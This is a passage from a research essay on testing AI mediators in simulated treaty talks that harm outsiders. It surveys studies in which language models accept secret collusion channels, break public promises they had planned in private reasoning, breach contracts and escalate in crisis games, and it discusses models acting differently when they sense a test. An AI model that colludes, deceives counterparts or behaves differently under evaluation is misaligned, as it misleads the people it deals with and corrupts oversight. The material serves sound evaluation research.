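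Someone could accept these numbers and still think the mediator should refuse, because drafting the milder deal means taking part in harming C, even if A and B would otherwise have found a less careful helper. A doctor who won't supervise torture reasons the same way, even if the prisoner would be safer with a doctor in the room. An experiment can't show whether complicity matters apart from outcomes, but it can estimate how much refusal harms C, which is 65 points whenever refusal drives away a pair that redesign would have kept.

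Refusal also works better when all capable mediators practice it than when only one does. If they all refused, A and B's only alternative would be to negotiate without a mediator. An experimenter can test this by removing the permissive mediator from some of the menus.

### The outsider's incentive to exaggerate

The easiest way for a mediator to learn how much a deal would harm C is to ask C. But asking partly discloses the negotiation to C, and C has its own reason to mislead the mediator.

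Suppose C exaggerates all its losses by the same proportion, and the mediator believes it. If C exaggerates by anything from just over a fifth to a half, the mediator proposes the full drought release, as it does with the overestimate in the reservoir game, and C loses 20 points instead of 25.

If C exaggerates by more than half, no deal that A and B would accept appears to fit the cap. If the mediator then refuses to help and the talks collapse, C loses nothing. But if A and B would reach a deal without the mediator more than 28% of the time, the threshold worked out earlier, C would do better on average by telling the truth.

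To test whether C exaggerates its losses, the experimenter can give C a representative who earns C's points and states its losses when the mediator asks, then compare those statements with the score sheet. In another version, the mediator could check one claim against river data and discount the rest if that claim proves false. A mediator that discounts everything C says would not be misled by exaggeration, but it would also miss real harm.

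### How strategically language models behave

When language models play the principals, the two-stage test is useful only if they respond to incentives like these. Several studies from 2026 suggest that many models would, at least when they are instructed to do well for themselves.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) is the closest study to the switching case. Zeng and Rudzicz offered twelve models a secret advantage in four-player games, either a private channel to one partner or private hints about strategy. They told the models that the advantage was unfair to the other players. Ten of the models accepted both kinds at least 98% of the time.

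Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer that mentioned unfairness, but both accepted some offers that didn't. Without that mention, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. When the offer explicitly raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less.

The partner also had to consent, just as both principals must agree to switch. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but nearly always picked Claude as its partner. Claude refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. In a card game between small models, a private channel raised the allies' average score from about 10 points to 32 and made the final scores less equal.

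The wording of the menu will therefore affect how many principals switch. Fewer will probably choose a mediator described as one that "ignores harm to neighbouring states" than one that "concentrates on the parties' interests", even if the two behave identically. The wording of the principals' goals matters too. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel.

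Models also break promises often. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six classic games, such as sharing a fishery or splitting a restaurant bill. Each model saw its own and the other players' public announcements, then chose its real action in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and averages ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke them in 72.9% of cases where they could gain without hurting the group, and in 38.4% of cases where their gain hurt the group.

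The experimenters assigned the promises, so the models broke commitments they had not chosen. In most cases, their written reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. A mediator that looks for admissions of bad faith in the principals' reasoning would miss most such cases.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models make their own promises. Groups of five played ten rounds of each game, and in every round they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. Across the games, Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%, and GPT-5.2's from 15.3% to 96.7%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already written more than 90% of the breaks into their private plans. Models that plan to break an announcement before making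 it could presumably also plan around a mediator's published rule.

Behaviour also changed with experience. In the restaurant game, Claude broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second and 12% to 28% after that, so a one-round test would have greatly overstated how often it breaks them.

Mixing models changed the results again. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round in the restaurant game, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama acted as if it believed the others' announcements, and the Claude agents took advantage of this. A mediator's published policy is also an announcement, so if different models play A and B, one may believe it while the other waits to see whether the mediator follows it.

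The principals also have to keep to a redesigned deal after they sign it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, models also carried out 180 ready-made supply contracts with a program as the other party. Against programs that kept their side of the contract until the other party broke it, the models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, typically because it withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It was lowest for Gemini 3.6 Flash as a supplier.

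Breaches stayed common even when the contracts were easy to fulfil. They fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the models' instructions included a rule against breaking a contract first or a reminder of future dealings.

C's protection would be easier to break than the terms of those contracts. The customer and the supplier each had a partner who lost from a breach and could stop cooperating. The drought release in the reservoir deal protects only C, so if A and B both ignore it, neither has cheated the other. They end up with 70 and 64 points, and C loses 50 instead of 25. The test should therefore continue after signing and measure how much water A and B release.

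None of these experiments gave the models a mediator with a policy towards outsiders. The agents who lost were always players in the game, and no model had a chance to split a harmful agreement into smaller ones.

Models may also be worse at getting around a policy than a foreign ministry would be. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models accurately represented the other side's preferences in their reasoning but didn't reliably use them to get better deals. A model might likewise understand the harm cap and never think of splitting the deal. To check for this, the experimenter can explain deal-splitting to the principals in some runs. If C loses much more in those runs, the policy did well in the others only because the principals hadn't thought of splitting the deal, and a ministry's lawyers probably would.

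## What the tests can and cannot show about negotiations between states

Real treaty talks involve lawyers, parliaments, spies and decades of shared history, and the games so far contain almost none of this. The games are still of some use, but these omissions limit what anyone can conclude from them. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) explains why AI systems for foreign policy are hard to test, and most of its reasons apply to a mediator.

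### What the games leave out

Governments can do far more than any game allows. In the reservoir game, A and B have nine possible deals, and Diplomacy has a fixed rulebook. Real negotiators can add a railway or a loan to a deal, and Pozniak and Sania point out that governments can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. A short list of deals can make redesign look worse than it is, because the list may not include a milder deal that real negotiators could invent. It can also make redesign look better than it is, because picking the best of nine deals is much easier than thinking of a new one.

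A score sheet also fixes in advance what each party wants. Real governments keep their preferences partly private and deliberately misrepresent them. They also pursue security, legitimacy, economic gain and their own political survival at once, with no agreed way to trade one against another. Judging whether a deal succeeded is therefore partly political. Even two ministries in State C might disagree about whether losing some water in return for cheap electricity counts as harm.

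The deal then needs approval at home. Suppose A's parliament rejects the milder reservoir deal half of the time because it knows A could get a better one, and A and B then make the harmful deal on their own. C would do worse than if the mediator had refused to help and its refusal stopped the harmful deal half of the time. A parliamentary vote, which the game leaves out, can therefore reverse the ranking of the two policies.

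A treaty's effects may take years to appear and can reach people nobody had in mind. Pozniak and Sania give the example of a failed mediation between two states, which can cause a refugee crisis and burden distant countries. In the reservoir game, C loses nothing if the talks collapse. If a collapse instead led to fighting in which C lost more than 25 points, refusal would hurt C more than the milder deal does, even if A and B never reached an agreement by themselves.

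Few researchers have tested AI on anything close to negotiations between states. Pozniak and Sania used keyword matching to screen the titles and abstracts of nearly 80,000 records from 2018 to April 2026, then checked 1,370 candidates more closely and found 12 relevant papers. Seven use games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as substitutes for statecraft. The other five concern real-world matters such as military advice and territorial disputes, and none of their titles mentions mediation. A check of 500 rejected records found no missed papers, but the screen could miss relevant work not mentioned in a title or abstract, and governments may have classified tests of their own.

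### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

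No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. This matters for disclosure because the reservoir game assumed that A and B would switch to a milder deal once C could hurt them enough. If models like these played the principals, they might respond to C's threat by hardening their positions. But Payne's games were contests that one side had to win, so they provide little evidence of how the same models would behave when a decent compromise is available.

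Claude won every game without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won none, but with a deadline GPT-5.2 won 75% and Claude only a third. Each model played only 12 games against the others, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But if a deadline can reverse a ranking of models, it might also reverse a ranking of mediator policies, so a policy test should include talks with and without deadlines.

Any single figure for how much harm simulated governments do to outsiders depends heavily on which model plays them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models and counted their attacks on civilian targets. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90.

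In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Those models are long out of date.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and four exercises from American university courses, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from lists of three to six options. Six models received the same background material and options.

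The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Random choices from lists of that length would match about 17% to 33% of the time, so agreement in the second round was hardly better than chance.

The drop in agreement may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, but the published instructions asked each model to choose for every country in both rounds at once. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had no second round. A different group of students might also have chosen differently, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary human variation.

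The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and seldom used openly adversarial reasoning. Solopova and colleagues suggest that this may limit the models' ability to represent the full range of government thinking. A simulated government that always speaks of cooperation may be too easy for a mediator to persuade.

### The Greenland game

The simulation closest to a deal made without consulting an affected outsider is about Greenland. In 1951, the United States and Denmark signed a defence agreement without meaningfully consulting the Greenlanders. Two years later, construction of the American air base at Thule forced an Inughuit community to relocate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) describes this history and presents a game about the recent American push to acquire the island. In each of five rounds, models playing the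 United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada choose from eight actions, such as making an offer, applying economic pressure or appealing to an institution.

The share of aggressive actions in the English-language games rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the instructions presented an American takeover as a real possibility, but was only 10.9% when they emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. This suggests that a mediator could strongly influence simulated principals by describing a harm as a breach of the outsider's rights. Real governments would probably react less, because they have usually heard the legal argument many times.

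Adl and Williams document a serious problem with their data. They could confirm that real models played only 2,185 of the 3,615 games in their archive. Most of the others came from a stand-in program that produced artificial replies. Judging by its size, the English sample still includes 317 of these games, which make up about an eighth of it.

The problem is worse for one of the main findings, that the United States obtained concessions peacefully in 58 games. Of these, 49 were in Danish or Chinese, and Adl and Williams found no confirmed model replies in either language. The result is therefore almost useless as evidence about peaceful deals. Researchers running a policy test should record every model call and check the records before anyone analyses the results.

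Adl and Williams also compare the models' actions with those of governments in real territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015, using the International Crisis Behavior dataset. The comparison can reveal model actions that governments hardly ever take, but those governments faced different disputes and had different options. Adl and Williams say the most valuable next check would be to have people play the Greenland game itself, which nobody has done.

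In a benchmark from the CSIS Futures Lab, models recommended different levels of escalation depending on which country they acted for. The names in a scenario can therefore change the results even when the interests at stake are the same. An experimenter could run the reservoir game once with invented countries and again with real ones, and check whether the policies rank in the same order.

### Role-play as a forecast

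Defenders of simulation can cite evidence that role-play predicts real decisions, although the role-players were people rather than models. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting how six real conflicts ended. Some students judged which of several listed decisions was most likely, and experts in game theory did the same using their own methods. Other students played the people involved, negotiated for up to about an hour, and recorded the decision they reached.

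The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time. The game theorists were right 37% of the time, and the students who used only their judgement were right 28% of the time, about the same as chance (27%).

Other researchers suggested that game theory might do better on other kinds of conflict, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists seemed to prefer. The next table shows the share of correct forecasts for some of the conflicts. The average excludes the drug company's case because it appears only in the earlier study.

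| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and their employer over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Average of the eight conflicts in the 2005 study | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |
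| Drug company with absent consumers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |

The 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria closely resembles the reservoir game. Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the water reaching Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia tried to mediate. Nine of ten student groups reached the same decision as the governments. But Iraq took part in the negotiations and had an army, so the case is like a warning to an outsider with plenty of leverage.

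The drug company's case comes closer to a deal that harms an outsider. The role-players acted as members of the company's board, and nobody represented the people who took the drug. Game theorists did better than the role-plays only in this conflict, although a difference of that size could easily be chance. Green discusses a possible explanation, that the board members acted in their own interest, as standard theory assumes. One case is far too little to establish that this is generally true when the injured party is absent, but if it is, a simple scorable game may predict behaviour towards outsiders better than its critics expect.

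Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that biases in the design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's advantage was probably larger than the accuracy figures showed. Armstrong had supplied much of the role-play data. Green replied to other commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) and concluded that their concerns did not undermine the case for role-play.

Two weaknesses matter more for treaties. The participants chose from a short list that contained the right answer, whereas real negotiators have to come up with the options themselves. Also, only one of the nine conflicts was between states.

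The benefit of role-playing seems to come from interaction. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) found that forecasters did not become more accurate by thinking about the parties' roles, while groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. A single model that chooses for every country, as in Solopova's study, is more like a forecaster who only thinks about the roles. Separate models that negotiate with one another are closer to the groups, but they may not be as accurate.

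Predicting one decision is also easier than comparing policies. Green could check each forecast against what happened. A researcher checking a mediator test in the same way would need to know what Iraq and Syria would have done if Saudi Arabia had refused to help or had proposed a different deal, but can observe only the outcome of what Saudi Arabia actually did.

### When a model knows that it is a test

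A model may behave differently if it detects that nothing real is at stake. A mediator might take more care of outsiders because the scenario looks like a test of its ethics. Principals might become more aggressive because a simulated war harms nobody. Either change would distort the comparison, and both could happen in the same run.

In many simulations, models don't have to work out that the situation isn't real. The instructions in Solopova and colleagues' study told the models that they were conducting a simulation. The Greenland game's eight labelled actions and Payne's ladder of escalation also don't resemble a diplomat's ordinary work. Human role-players know that they are role-playing too, and Green's students still predicted many decisions well, but their success doesn't show that models are equally unaffected by knowing they are in a simulation.

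Recognition of the test is most damaging when the experimenter wants to learn how a mediator behaves by default. Assigning the mediator a policy reduces this problem, but recognition can still affect how the principals react. For instance, they might accept a redesigned treaty because they have guessed that the experiment is about fairness to neighbours.

An experimenter can write the brief to look like real government papers and, in half of the runs, add a sentence saying that the talks are an exercise. If the rate of harmful deals differs between the two versions, the model's beliefs about the setting evidently affect its behaviour. If the rate is the same, the model may behave the same way in tests and real talks, or it may have recognised the test in both versions, and the experimenter can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

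A model can suspect that it is being tested and act on that suspicion without writing it down, so written reasoning that doesn't mention the test proves little. Developers also keep updating their models, so a reassuring result may not apply to the version that a ministry uses next year. Pozniak and Sania therefore recommend testing such systems repeatedly.

### Replaying old treaties

Historical negotiations are more realistic tests than games because they involve real documents and interests. We also know which outsiders suffered, but a language model was probably trained on accounts of the outcome, so it may be repeating those accounts when it appears to predict a harm.

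A model tested on a historical negotiation may already have read about the outcome. For example, if a mediator is given the 1951 papers on the defence of Greenland and warns that a base at Thule could displace the local population, it may be drawing on accounts of the relocation that followed, whereas a human adviser who gave the same warning in 1951 would have shown good judgement. The model's estimate of harm would then be much more accurate than it could be in talks about a new treaty, so the test would make disclosure and redesign in particular look more effective than they would be in those talks.

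Changing the names partly solves this problem. Green disguised the parties, asked participants whether they recognised the conflict, and left out the forecasts of anyone who identified it correctly. Nobody recognised the three new conflicts. Disguising a conflict from a language model is harder, because the model has been trained on far more history than a student has read. An Arctic island, a powerful ally and an air base are enough to suggest Greenland, even if the brief renames it.

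The experimenter can change more than the names, for example by moving the island to the tropics and replacing the air base with a port. To check whether the model still recognizes the case, the experimenter can ask a separate copy to identify it or to predict the outcome before any negotiation takes place. If the copy predicts the outcome much better than people who have the same brief but don't know the case, it is probably relying on memory.

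A more revealing check is to change a fact that determines who is harmed. The brief for the Thule case, for example, could place the settlement a hundred kilometres from the planned base, so that no one has a reason to move. A mediator that still warns of a forced relocation is drawing on the historical case rather than the brief.

Each change made to disguise a historical case removes some of the realism that made it attractive, so a heavy disguise can remove a lot. Moving a port to the tropics changes its military value, and disguising the two governments removes their particular reasons for trusting each other. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using negotiations that began after the model's training data ended. But they must then wait years to learn whom the treaty harmed, and the next generation of models will have been trained on accounts of it.

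Famous cases are also a biased sample, because historians write more about treaties that turned out badly for somebody than about those that left the neighbours unharmed. Any historical test therefore needs to include ordinary treaties as well.

### How far each conclusion carries

Some critics think that nobody should reduce foreign policy to test scores, because a benchmark can turn a political judgement into a technical one. Defenders of simulation can reply that governments will choose mediators anyway, and that without tests they have to rely on opinion. That reply has some force, because students' unaided judgement was hardly better than chance in Green's studies, but Green did not test the judgement of diplomats.

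A policy's failure in a simple game is useful evidence against it, but only if the game contained what the policy needs to work. The reservoir game has honest score sheets, two principals and no parliament, so redesign should be easier there than in real talks. If principals keep rejecting milder deals that would benefit both of them, supporters of redesign need to explain why governments would behave better. They may be able to do so if the game lacked something that real talks have. For example, disclosure to C fails when C has no leverage, but it might still work for a country that controls a vital port.

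Defenders of the tests could make a stronger claim about failures that follow from the mediator's policy itself. If the policy caps the harm to outsiders clause by clause, negotiators can get around the cap by splitting a deal into more clauses. This would work for foreign ministers as well as for language models, and no further experiment is needed to show it.

Success in a simple game is weaker evidence, because real negotiations have obstacles that the game lacks. It becomes moderate evidence if the same ranking of policies appears with different payoffs, with several models and with human players. If outsiders do better under redesign than under refusal in all of these versions, the result can't come from one set of payoffs that happened to favor redesign, or from one model's habit of agreeing too readily. Andric's experiments showed that this habit can depend on something as small as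 private notes.

The versions may still all omit the same thing. If they all leave out parliaments, for example, they will miss the reversal that a parliamentary vote can cause. They will also mislead if governments respond to a policy by changing mediators and the test doesn't allow this. Defenders can answer that human players need not resemble diplomats for the results to be informative, since Green's students predicted the decisions of governments and company boards. That is a good reason to take a consistent ranking seriously, and to include human players before trusting it.

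The size of an effect in a game does not carry over to negotiations between states. In the reservoir game, redesigning the deal reduces C's loss from 90 to 25 points because the score sheet makes that possible, and careful testing cannot convert those points into farmland or lives. The benefit of refusal depends on how often governments would conclude the deal anyway, which nobody has measured. Estimating that rate from the historical record and putting it into the game would help to exclude some extreme results, but past governments never faced an AI mediator that refused, and they could not quickly switch to another model.

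These tests also have too few runs to detect rare disasters reliably. Suppose that disclosure to an outsider starts a war once in every 500 negotiations. An experiment with 97 runs has an 82% chance of containing no war at all. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 1,500 runs, and the resulting estimate would still apply only to models in a simulation.

Simulations can still reveal a disaster that nobody had thought of. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) defends role-play because it can produce unlikely but very serious events that standard forecasting misses. A single run in which C bombs the dam after a warning would be worth studying because a mediator's designers could try to prevent that sequence of events, although they would not know how likely it was.

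The tests also can't show whether states would trust the mediator, because simulated principals have no real secrets to lose. A foreign ministry would want to know which company runs the model, which government can read its records, and what happened when it last made a mistake. Pozniak and Sania note that states and vendors both have reasons to hide the answers. A game that lets players withhold documents or dismiss the mediator could show which policies make a mediator less attractive, all else being equal, but not whether either government would let it mediate.

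### From games to advice in real talks

Serving or former diplomats could replace the simulated principals in an exercise. Two diplomats would represent each state, and colleagues in another room would play the ministry or parliament that has to approve the deal. A third team would play the outsider and learn of the talks only if the mediator disclosed them. The organisers would assign the mediator's policy at random and use an invented treaty.

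The exercise should last at least a day. When Green had two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators act out the nurses' dispute, neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, although student groups typically needed 45 minutes to an hour. Both professional groups still chose the decision made in the real dispute when asked how the talks would have ended.

Such exercises will always be small. To reliably detect a fall in the harmful-deal rate from 90% to 40%, the organisers need about 13 groups per policy. With four policies and four principals per group, that requires 208 diplomats, not counting those who play the outsider. A more realistic aim is to learn whether diplomats behave as the simulations predicted and, if not, why. Organisers could give the same brief to language models beforehand and ask the diplomats to mark every move that no government would make.

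A model could then advise human mediators in real talks, with the parties' consent. Pozniak and Sania suggest giving AI narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as listing the affected parties or flagging risky clauses in a draft, and leaving decisions to an accountable person. They also recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone and the two working together. To help protect outsiders, the model might list every country that a draft treaty could affect, estimate the loss to each, and propose one change that would reduce it.

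At first, nobody involved in the talks should see this advice. The mediators would write their own list, and an independent panel would later compare it with the model's. The panel could count the outsiders that only the model listed and the warnings that experts considered baseless. If the advice proved useful, mediators in later talks could read it and decide what to tell the principals. Fisheries agreements or local water disputes would be safer to start with than a ceasefire.

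Trials like these can test how well a model estimates harm and how often people accept the clauses it redesigns. They can't responsibly test some policies, because nobody could justify choosing at random which real governments to warn about a secret treaty, or withdrawing help from peace talks to see whether they collapse. For those policies, exercises with diplomats may be the most realistic experiment available.

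Even the estimates of harm will be hard to score. If the model predicts that farmers downstream will lose a fifth of their water and the states build the dam as planned, river gauges can show whether it was right. If the mediators change the deal because of the warning, nobody will observe the predicted loss. The panel would then have to judge whether the estimate followed from the river data and the text of the draft. Pozniak and Sania recommend this kind of check on the process when outcomes can't settle the matter.
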